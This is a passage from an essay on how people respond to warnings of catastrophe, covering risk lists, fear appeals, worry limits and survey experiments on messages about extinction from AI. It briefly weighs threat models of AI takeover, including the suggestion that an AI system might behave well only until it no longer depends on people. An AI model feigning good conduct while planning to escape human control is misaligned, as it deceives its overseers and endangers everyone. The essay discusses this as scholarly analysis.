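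Dilution seems most likely when a list mixes catastrophes with ordinary troubles. The Forum ranks an economic downturn and inflation alongside the collapse of ecosystems, which suits its purpose but might give readers the impression that global risks are mostly survivable. Bostrom's list has a different weakness, since a reader who finds the simulation entry silly may trust the rest of the list less and lower her estimate of every danger.

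By contrast, the 2023 Statement on AI Risk listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which most people already take seriously. If people average the seriousness of risks listed together, this should make AI seem more serious, at least to those who had thought it a minor risk.

To test whether listing many risks together causes complacency, researchers could add short passages on supervolcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars to a text about extinction by AI. They would also need a comparison group that reads the same text with equally long passages about something harmless, since the extra length alone may bore people.

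### Why a list might raise concern

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) makes the opposite prediction. They argued that people judge the probability of a *description* of an event, not of the event itself. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

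where s(A) is the support for A. When someone breaks a general description into named cases, the cases together usually have more support than the general description had, because each name reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked.

Suppose "extinction this century" has a support of 1 in a reader's mind and "survival" has a support of 9. She will put the chance of extinction at 1/10, or 10%. A writer then replaces "extinction" with "extinction by AI, an engineered pandemic, nuclear war or anything else". If these four cases have supports of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the total is 2. Her estimate then rises to 2/11, or 18%, even though she has learned nothing new about any of the dangers.

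Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. One group put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, and the separate estimates added up to 53%.

Unpacking can also affect what people say they would pay. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay about $42 on average for insurance that covered a hospital stay for "any reason", but $47 for insurance that covered one for "any disease or accident", though the first policy covers at least as much.

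Naming cases can also lower the estimate, depending on which cases are named. When Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) named common examples of a category, such as heart disease and cancer, people's estimates stayed about the same or rose a little. When they named less typical ones, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, and added "or any other" disease, the estimates fell. People seem to have thought mainly about the less typical examples and neglected the common ones covered by "any other."

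This result helps reconcile support theory with dilution. Support theory applies when a writer describes the same event in more detail, while dilution applies when a writer adds more items to a set that people judge as a whole. In both cases, weak examples can lower the judgement. The table below shows what these findings would predict for lists of catastrophes, though nobody has tested those predictions.

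| Original message | New message | Reader's task | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | Extinction from AI, an engineered pandemic, nuclear war or anything else | Estimate the chance | Rises |
| Extinction from any cause | Extinction from a supervolcano, an exploding star or anything else | Estimate the chance | May fall |
| AI | AI, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | Say how serious these dangers are as a group | Falls |
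| AI | AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war | Say how serious these dangers are as a group | Changes little, or rises |

The same list could therefore make a reader think extinction is more likely than she had supposed, yet leave her with a milder overall impression of the subject. That would widen the gap between what she believes and what she feels. It would also give her a well-informed way to acknowledge the danger and move on, which is what Zupančič means by disavowal. Both suggestions go well beyond what the experiments show.

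### Is there only so much worry?

Even if each item on a list is frightening, people might worry less about some of them because of the others. Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. In a study of Argentine farmers, those who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics. Concern about climate change also seemed to fall after the 2008 financial crisis.

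If worry is finite, a reader who knows of one danger and learns of four more divides the same total worry among five, while a reader who averages may end up with less worry in total. A finite pool of worry would therefore make it harder to campaign about a single risk, but it would not by itself make people complacent about catastrophe in general.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the idea, because a frightening new threat arrived almost everywhere at once. They studied whether it displaced climate change and got different results for attention and for worry.

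Attention to climate change clearly fell after the pandemic began. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted the links that Americans shared on Facebook. The median daily share that mentioned climate change or global warming fell by 80%, from 0.25% between August 2019 and late March 2020 to 0.05% over the next four and a half months. The absolute number of such links also fell, so the drop was not only due to the larger volume of pandemic news. Sharing recovered for a while in the autumn, during record wildfires in the western states.

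Worry about climate change mostly did not fall in the UK when COVID-19 arrived. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, their rating fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. In the second survey, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% chose COVID-19. But the proportion of British tweets containing the word "climate" had fallen by more than half.

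Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. An earlier version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported the same result for terrorism, which has little to do with COVID-19 or climate change.

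By contrast, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), an analysis of nearly 24 million tweets about climate change, found fewer expressions of fear and anxiety when COVID-19 was surging. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. This may be compatible with the findings of Evensen and colleagues, who asked people how serious they thought climate change was, because people can feel less about a threat while still judging it serious. But that doesn't explain the findings of Sisco and colleagues, who did ask about worry. The wording of the tweets may also have changed only because different people were tweeting, or because anxious people were tweeting about something else.

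War does not seem to make people worry less about other risks either. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. Perhaps living through one disaster makes people more alert to others. But the survey was done only once, and people who tend to give strong answers or worry about everything would produce the same pattern.

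These studies all concern actual events, whereas a list only mentions them. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of a list. In it, Genschel and colleagues found that Europeans supported climate policies less when a message also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than when it mentioned only the climate. However, in an experiment in Germany by Rinscheid and Koos, the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action. So naming a second crisis can weaken support for dealing with the first, but it doesn't always.

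Limited attention is a more practical problem. A speaker with ten minutes to cover five catastrophes has two minutes for each, which is too short to explain why anyone should think AI could kill everybody. Even listeners who are able to worry about all five may then leave with the conclusions but not the arguments for them.

### Dividing money among several risks

A list also affects how people divide resources. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. Each person had $100 million to divide among three projects, each of which reduced the chance of a different disaster. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would help, and their goal was to maximise the chance that none of the three would happen.

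Humanity survives only if it survives every risk, so the chances multiply. If *sᵢ* is the chance of surviving risk *i* without any spending, *vᵢ* is the amount spent on it and *aᵢ* is how much each unit of spending raises that chance, then

overall chance of survival = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃).

Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% improves our chance of surviving both more than raising the 40% to 80% does, since 9% × 40% is 3.6%, while 4% × 80% is 3.2%. The five-point gain helps more than the forty-point gain because it more than doubles one of the chances, while the forty-point gain just doubles the other.

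The best plan depends on the ratio *sᵢ*/*aᵢ*. A risk deserves money first if the chance of surviving it is low or if spending on it works well. The planner spends on the risk with the lowest ratio until its ratio rises to match the next lowest, then divides further spending between those two, and so on until the money runs out.

For example, suppose the chances of surviving three risks are 20%, 60% and 90%, and spending the whole budget on one of them would raise that risk's survival chance to 60%, 90% or 99% respectively. With no spending, the chance of surviving all three is 10.8%. An equal split raises it to 21.7%, which is a third lower than the 32.4% achieved by spending everything on the first risk.

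Participants tended to split the money too evenly. They correctly gave more to projects that worked well, but too little to the risks that people were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues predicted these choices better with a simple model in which participants considered the danger and the effectiveness of spending separately, instead of taking their ratio.

The researchers then tried two other ways of presenting the problem. One described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. The other also told people how many times larger the chance of avoiding a disaster would become if they spent the whole budget on that disaster. Neither improved people's choices. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed a question checking that they understood the task, compared with about a third in the other groups.

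Real spending on catastrophic risk may not work like this. Elga and colleagues assumed that each dollar spent on a risk helps as much as the last, which they acknowledge is usually unrealistic. If the first few million dollars do the most good, spreading money across risks makes more sense. The participants also faced some very high risks. In Ord's table, the chance of surviving each risk is at least 90%, so it matters much less which risk a planner reduces by a given amount. Cutting a 10% risk to 9% would raise humanity's overall chance of survival by a factor of 1.011, and removing a 1% risk altogether would raise it by a factor of 1.010. With risks this low, the planner can mostly compare projects by how many percentage points of risk each removes.

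Spreading money too evenly across risks could still do harm. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found in 2001 that some savers make a similar mistake with their pensions, dividing their contributions equally among the funds on offer. If planners treated a list of catastrophes this way, their budget would depend on how the list was divided into entries. Pandemics would get one share as a single entry, but two if the list separated natural and engineered pandemics.

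Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers show decision-makers several plans for the whole budget, each with an estimate of how far it would reduce the total risk, instead of having them choose projects one at a time. Similar help could be given to readers of any list of catastrophes. If the author states the combined risk, as Ord did, readers don't have to work it out and have less reason to average the separate risks.

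### What lists are good for

People often judge numbers better when they can compare them. Christopher Hsee showed this in 1998 with two sets of crockery. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger, but people who saw both offered slightly more for the larger. Similarly, someone who reads about asteroids one week and AI the next may find them equally alarming, but Ord's table shows that he thinks AI is 100,000 times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

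A list can also remind people of what they have forgotten. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a chart of reasons why a car might not start, with a final category for all other problems. When the chart was complete, people put the chance of "other" problems at about 8%. When the researchers removed several major causes, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but people put it at only 14%. Most of them hadn't noticed how much was missing. A government that planned only for the dangers already in the news could likewise underestimate the ones it had left out.

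Dangers that look unrelated may share a cause or a remedy. Ord calls war between great powers a "risk factor" because it might lead to a nuclear exchange and encourage governments to build biological weapons or rush the development of AI. A campaigner who works on only one of those dangers might leave preventing such a war to somebody else. Food stores are one shared remedy, because a nuclear war, a supervolcano or a large asteroid could each fill the air with enough dust or soot to ruin harvests.

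## Fear, helplessness and action

Many warnings of extinction don't suggest anything readers could ask their governments to do. Readers who don't act on such a warning may be frightened and unable to think of anything useful to do, rather than numb. If they learn that food stockpiles would help after several kinds of disaster, they can ask their governments to build them.

A numb person accepts that the danger is serious but reports little feeling about it, while a helpless person reports strong feeling but knows of no response worth making. The helpless person may push the subject out of her mind and, a week later, also report little feeling, so the two can be hard to tell apart by then. To distinguish them, researchers would have to ask people how they feel right after the warning, and then offer some of them a remedy.

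| | Judges the danger serious? | Feeling straight after the warning | Likely response to a workable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconvinced | No | Little | Ignores it |
| Numb | Yes | Little | Agrees with it, but may not get round to it |
| Helpless | Yes | Strong | Takes it up |

### Controlling the danger or the fear

Psychologists call a message that tries to frighten people into following a recommendation a fear appeal. The communication researcher Kim Witte set out a theory of why some fear appeals fail in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied it to warnings about technology and the environment. Her "extended parallel process model" works like this:

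1. A person appraises the threat. She considers how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she stops there.
2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and appraises efficacy, meaning whether a response would work and whether she could carry it out. If the message doesn't tell her, she relies on her experience and existing beliefs.
3. If she thinks she can deal with the threat, she tries to control the *danger*. Someone worried about skin cancer buys sunscreen.
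4. If the threat seems too much for her, she tries to control her *fear*. She avoids the subject, plays down the danger or decides that the speaker is manipulating her.

The perceived threat therefore determines how strongly a person responds, and her sense of efficacy determines the kind of response. Someone with moderate confidence in a remedy will at first do more as the danger grows. But past what Witte calls the critical point, the danger seems insurmountable and she gives up, so frightening her further would make her do less.

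Witte contrasts two hazards that people did little about. In 1988 American health authorities advised about 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a natural gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people were interested. They stopped at the first step because they thought the gas was not very dangerous or that their own homes had less of it than average. Witte describes fallout from nuclear weapons as the opposite kind of hazard, one that people dread and don't know how to avoid.

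She also cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, taken after the Chernobyl accident. Only 11% wanted to know more about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Governments at the time were mostly telling people that their reactors were safe.

### A warning that names no action

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it doesn't tell ordinary readers what to do. On Witte's model, a reader who believes the statement becomes afraid and looks for a response. Finding none in the statement, she relies on what she already thinks. If she thinks one person can't make a difference, as Fuld and Nevin found many people did about nuclear war, she will start to control her fear. She might stop reading about AI, or decide that AI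 companies are advertising how powerful their products are. An observer could easily mistake the first reaction for warning fatigue and the second for ordinary scepticism.

The model doesn't fit some of the people it should explain, because it assumes that anyone who sees a threat as likely and severe will fear it. Carlsmith saw the threat from AI that way, but it didn't feel real to him. Someone in his position never reaches the choice between controlling the danger and controlling the fear, so a remedy might not be what he lacks.

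Witte's categories also suit illness better than politics. She lists "angry protests" by people who live beside a reactor, along with denial and avoidance, as ways of controlling fear. A smoker who gets angry at a health campaign does nothing to protect her lungs. But protest may be the only way the reactor's neighbours can affect the danger, and a campaigner on AI would count such a protest as a success.

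A low opinion of one's own efficacy can also be accurate. Suppose 100,000 letters would persuade a government to adopt a measure that cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. On average, each letter lowers that chance by one in 100 million, which does practically nothing for the writer's own safety but, with eight billion lives at stake, saves 80 lives. Whether the letter seems worth writing depends on which of these effects the writer has in mind, and someone frightened for herself and her children will probably think of the effect on their own safety.

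### What frightening messages do

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on fear appeals. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that stronger fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than weaker ones, though the correlations were only between 0.11 and 0.15. Fear appeals also produced more avoidance and hostility. People changed their behaviour most when a frightening message came with a convincing remedy.

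*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one measure.

| Kind of fear appeal | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
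| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Includes no such statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

The messages changed people only slightly, with an overall effect of 0.29, about the same size as the dilution effect in the drug experiments. They raised fear much more, by a full standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers measured it.

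Adding a statement about efficacy seems to double the effect of fear appeals, but appeals without one still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired, and no level of fear beyond which they became less effective. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). These results count against the idea that a warning without a remedy is generally worse than no warning.

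The comparison of messages with and without efficacy statements relies mostly on different studies, which also differed in other ways. Some researchers varied both fear and efficacy within one experiment, with mixed results. When Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella (2009) showed anti-smoking advertisements to 555 people, the more threatening ones made a large difference to intentions when accompanied by a strong efficacy message (0.81) but no difference without one (−0.01). But in Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise, the threat had its largest effect on women who had read nothing about efficacy.

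Critics doubt that fear is worth adding to a message. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, concluded that telling people how to cope, and especially that they can, promotes protective action more than threatening them does. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

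### From smoking to extinction

Of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify, 202 concerned health and 43 did not. This matters most for the finding about messages without efficacy statements, because a smoker who reads a frightening leaflet that gives no advice still knows that she could stop smoking. A reader who learns that AI could kill everyone may not know of any remedy, so the average of 0.21 could overstate the effect on her.

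The health messages also concerned dangers that readers could reduce for themselves whatever other people did, which nobody can do about extinction. Extinction is also an extreme case of a threat that is severe but may not seem likely. Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed how likely the danger was to affect the reader did change behaviour.

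Few studies measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes and intentions towards vaccination. Only one study checked who got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to uptake.

Three of the experiments in Tannenbaum's collection bear on the complacency claim because they varied how often people were exposed to the frightening message. In a 1969 experiment, the effect was 0.37 after one exposure and 0.10 after several. In a 1973 experiment, it was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. In a 1977 experiment, the message did worse than the comparison after one exposure and slightly worse still after several. In all three, the effect was lower after repeated exposure,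 which fits the complacency claim. But each experiment had 120 people or fewer, and even taken together, the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Sharing the news and planting the trees

The largest test of a frightening message about a global threat comes from climate research. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group read scientific facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style, while a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

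Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task to have real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight.

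The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, the most of the eleven interventions. But compared with reading a passage from Dickens, it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, which measured effort. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American that such messages can make people feel helpless and still motivate them to spread the word. That fits Witte's model, and the information people were asked to share included a remedy, eating less meat and dairy.

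But three other interventions also appeared to reduce tree planting, and two of them seem unlikely to make people feel helpless. One invited people to work with others. Another asked them to write to a child about what they had done, and wanted to do, to protect the planet. Like the gloomy message, these interventions took longer than the rest. People who had already spent several minutes on the survey may have planted fewer trees simply because they wanted to finish.

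When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, and five of the shorter interventions now seemed to increase planting. Those five included neither the gloomy message nor one that should have strengthened people's sense of efficacy by describing successful collective action, such as the recovery of the ozone layer. Half of all participants completed every page, so the task could not measure any further effort from them.

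The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people can share a warning without working on the problem, but weaker evidence that fear caused this. A better test would let people donate without spending any time, and ask how much they thought donating would help.

### Reminders of death

Terror management theory offers another reason why frightened people might turn away. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argued that people know they will die and would be terrified if they could not manage that knowledge. In their account, people who are thinking about death push the thought away or tell themselves it is a long way off. Once the thought has faded, they cling more firmly to their self-esteem and their culture's values, because these make them feel part of something that will outlast them.

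If this theory is right, we would expect readers to avoid or dispute a warning of extinction, even if it offers a remedy. Fear of extinction might be especially hard to manage, since extinction would also destroy the culture, nation and descendants that people rely on to outlast them. Anders had earlier made a similar point about dying within a world that carries on. Some advice on how to talk about AI risk relies on this theory.

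Tannenbaum and colleagues tested part of this theory. If people at first push thoughts of death away, messages that mention death should work better after a delay. Messages that used the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16 when researchers measured it the same day and 0.35 when they waited more than two weeks. Messages that never used the word had a same-day effect of 0.34. These differences run in the direction the theory predicts, but Tannenbaum's group did not count them as support because the intervals overlapped. The differences also come from comparing different experiments on different subjects. Even on the same day, messages that used the word had a small effect in the intended direction, so people had not simply rejected them.

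Most research on the theory concerns the second defence. In 1989 Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 judges in Tucson to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own deaths set it at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments found a fairly large average effect, though publication bias may have inflated it.

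In a well-known experiment from 1994, American students wrote about either their own deaths or watching television, and then judged the writers of two essays, one that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Those who wrote about death favoured the patriotic writer more strongly. In *Many Labs 4*, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the study in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. Some laboratories took advice from supporters of the theory behind the original experiment, and others designed their own versions. Neither set of laboratories found the effect.

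Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied that the team had not followed its own plan, which called for at least 40 people in each condition at each site. When they excluded the sites that had fallen short, they found the effect in the laboratories that had taken expert advice. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed the data under many rules for which people and sites to include, and most of the results favoured no effect. The objection about sample sizes was reasonable, but advice should not rest on a basic effect that appears only under one choice of rules.

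The failed replication tested whether thinking about death makes people defend their country, so it doesn't show that people face death calmly. Someone who closes an article about extinction is using a simpler defence, which is to avoid thinking about it. People could do that for the reason Witte gives, or because the article was unpleasant and they had something else to read. Researchers could test whether death itself drives readers away by warning one group that AI will kill everyone and another that it will leave everyone alive but permanently powerless, then suggesting the same action to both.

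## Experiments on messages about AI catastrophe

Listeners have less evidence for judging a warning about AI than one about smoking or nuclear war. Most people have known a smoker who fell ill, and anyone can look at photographs of Hiroshima. But nobody has seen an AI system destroy a city, experts disagree about how one would do it, and most people's idea of it comes from films.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the experts' disagreement by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable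 and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile AI, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence for ever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

Podcast guests are not typical members of the public, but a listener who has heard both men may have good reason to be unsure. If an experiment leaves her unmoved, the experimenter can't assume that her emotional response is faulty.

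### The tiger and the mole-rat

Agar and Vilaça think films have made people worry too much about AI. They take the word "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for a quality that leads people to treat a leader as having superhuman powers. Conservationists use it more loosely for animals. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça liken Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, to the tiger and climate change to the mole-rat.

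Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have only a finite pool of worry to divide among threats.
2. New evidence about a threat is a good reason to worry more about it, but a well-made film is not.
3. The *Terminator* films have made people worry more about superintelligence without giving them any evidence.
4. People therefore risk worrying too much about superintelligence and too little about duller threats.

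Agar and Vilaça illustrate the second step with *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus infects most of humanity. A scientific paper showing that the fungus had begun to infect mice would be a good reason to worry more about it, but good acting in the series would not.

They don't estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves, so they haven't shown that people worry about it too much. They also accept that a film can help when people worry too little, as *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) may have done for climate change. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is about right, *Terminator* may have done the same for AI. The first step of their argument is also doubtful, because the research on COVID-19 found better evidence of a limit on attention than on worry. The passage they quote from Elke Weber is in fact about attention.

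In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think instead that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people picture an AI takeover but make it seem to belong with superhero villains. If so, a threat can be easy to picture and still feel unreal, and a better image than nano-bots might not have helped Carlsmith.

### Unmoved because unconvinced

Many sceptics have a simpler explanation for public indifference, which is that the argument for extinction is weak. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain why they find it so. They are three academics and a Google vice president, and they wrote in response to the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. When one species wipes out another, they argue, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment, and they think AI is not in a position to do any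 of these:

- People supply AI with its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligent system would know this and want to keep people alive, at least until machines ran every mine, port, power station and chip factory.
- AI cannot hunt people unless somebody gives it control of weapons.
- Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them.

They call these conditions "checkpoints" because people would see each one approaching and could step in. They accept that AI could cause extinction but compare this to an asteroid strike, which is so unlikely that governments spend little on it.

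Someone who finds this convincing has good reason to stay calm. But checkpoints only help if people act when they reach them, and people may not notice one, because a company that automates a mine looks like any other company cutting costs. An AI system that understood its dependence on people might also behave well only until it stopped needing them. Ord estimates that the risk from AI is far higher than the risk from an asteroid, so comparing the two assumes an answer to the disputed question of how large the AI risk is.

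Other people distrust those giving the warnings. A sceptical essay in Undark said there was "no obvious path" from machine learning models to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape all control, a claim that has been harder to defend since the AI incidents of 2026. The essay also asked why people who profit from AI were leading the warnings about it, and suggested that addressing a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice from them than addressing present harms. Their financial interest is a reason to give their opinions less weight, but it does not make the danger smaller.

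Researchers can check the sceptical explanation. If people are unconvinced and not numb, they should rate extinction by AI as unlikely.

### A one-sentence warning

The Center for AI Safety, a research group, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...".

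The comparison meant they didn't have to explain how AI would kill anyone, so people who disagreed about that could all sign. It also showed readers that they had in mind the kind of problem governments deal with through treaties, inspections and public health agencies. If people average the risks in a list, the comparison may also make AI seem more serious.

But readers may also notice that AI is the only one of the three that has not killed large numbers of people. Richards and colleagues objected to the word "priority". They support some research on extinction by AI, but they would not rank it with pandemics and nuclear war, because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors went further, dismissing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and calling for discussion of "actual risks"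 instead.

In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with the Statement, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Respondents didn't have to choose which other problems should get less money, so they could sincerely call AI a global priority and still put several other problems ahead of it. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two members of Trippenbach's group work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

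Politicians quickly took up the subject in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, and the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. We can't tell how much of this was due to the Statement, because GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development both appeared two months before it.

The public seems to have been less curious. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These figures may exaggerate the contrast, because Google plots searches relative to the busiest point on the chart, so one large peak can make earlier searches look close to zero. People can also follow a subject in the news without searching for it.

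Trippenbach and colleagues also report that about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. If repeated warnings make people complacent, we might have expected it to fall. But AI also became much more capable during those years, which could have raised concern enough to offset any drop caused by repetition.

### Five headlines

Some critics of the Statement feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

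Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risks from AI, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be.

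The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so some differences would appear by chance. The last column shows which differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Holds up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
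| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

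The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third one. This is good evidence that seeing alarming headlines once doesn't reduce concern about bias or job losses. But people who follow the subject see such headlines for years, and a small effect could build up.

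The results also partly support the sceptics. People in the third experiment rated existential risks as clearly less likely than present harms, which suggests that many of them were unconvinced rather than numb. But they rated the impact of the two as about the same, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. They may have rated everything bad as an 8 or a 9 on a ten-point scale, or they may have been as insensitive to scale as the people in the survey about birds and oil ponds.

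The University of Zurich announced the results in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where Gilardi said that people were "much more worried" about present risks. The three ratings don't quite show this, because they measure what people thought AI could do and how much it would matter. A person can rate both highly without being worried.

### Which message comes last

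Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs ranked first overall, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

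This best–worst method makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly. But it measures only how the messages compare with one another. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 15% would sign after reading about extinction, and 30% would sign after reading about jobs. The extinction message would triple the number of signatures and still rank below the jobs message. Some theme would come last even if none of the messages had any effect.

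People were also predicting what would move them, and they may be wrong. In focus groups, participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and many thought they were responsible for retraining themselves. The winning theme may therefore lead to fewer letters to politicians than its score suggests.

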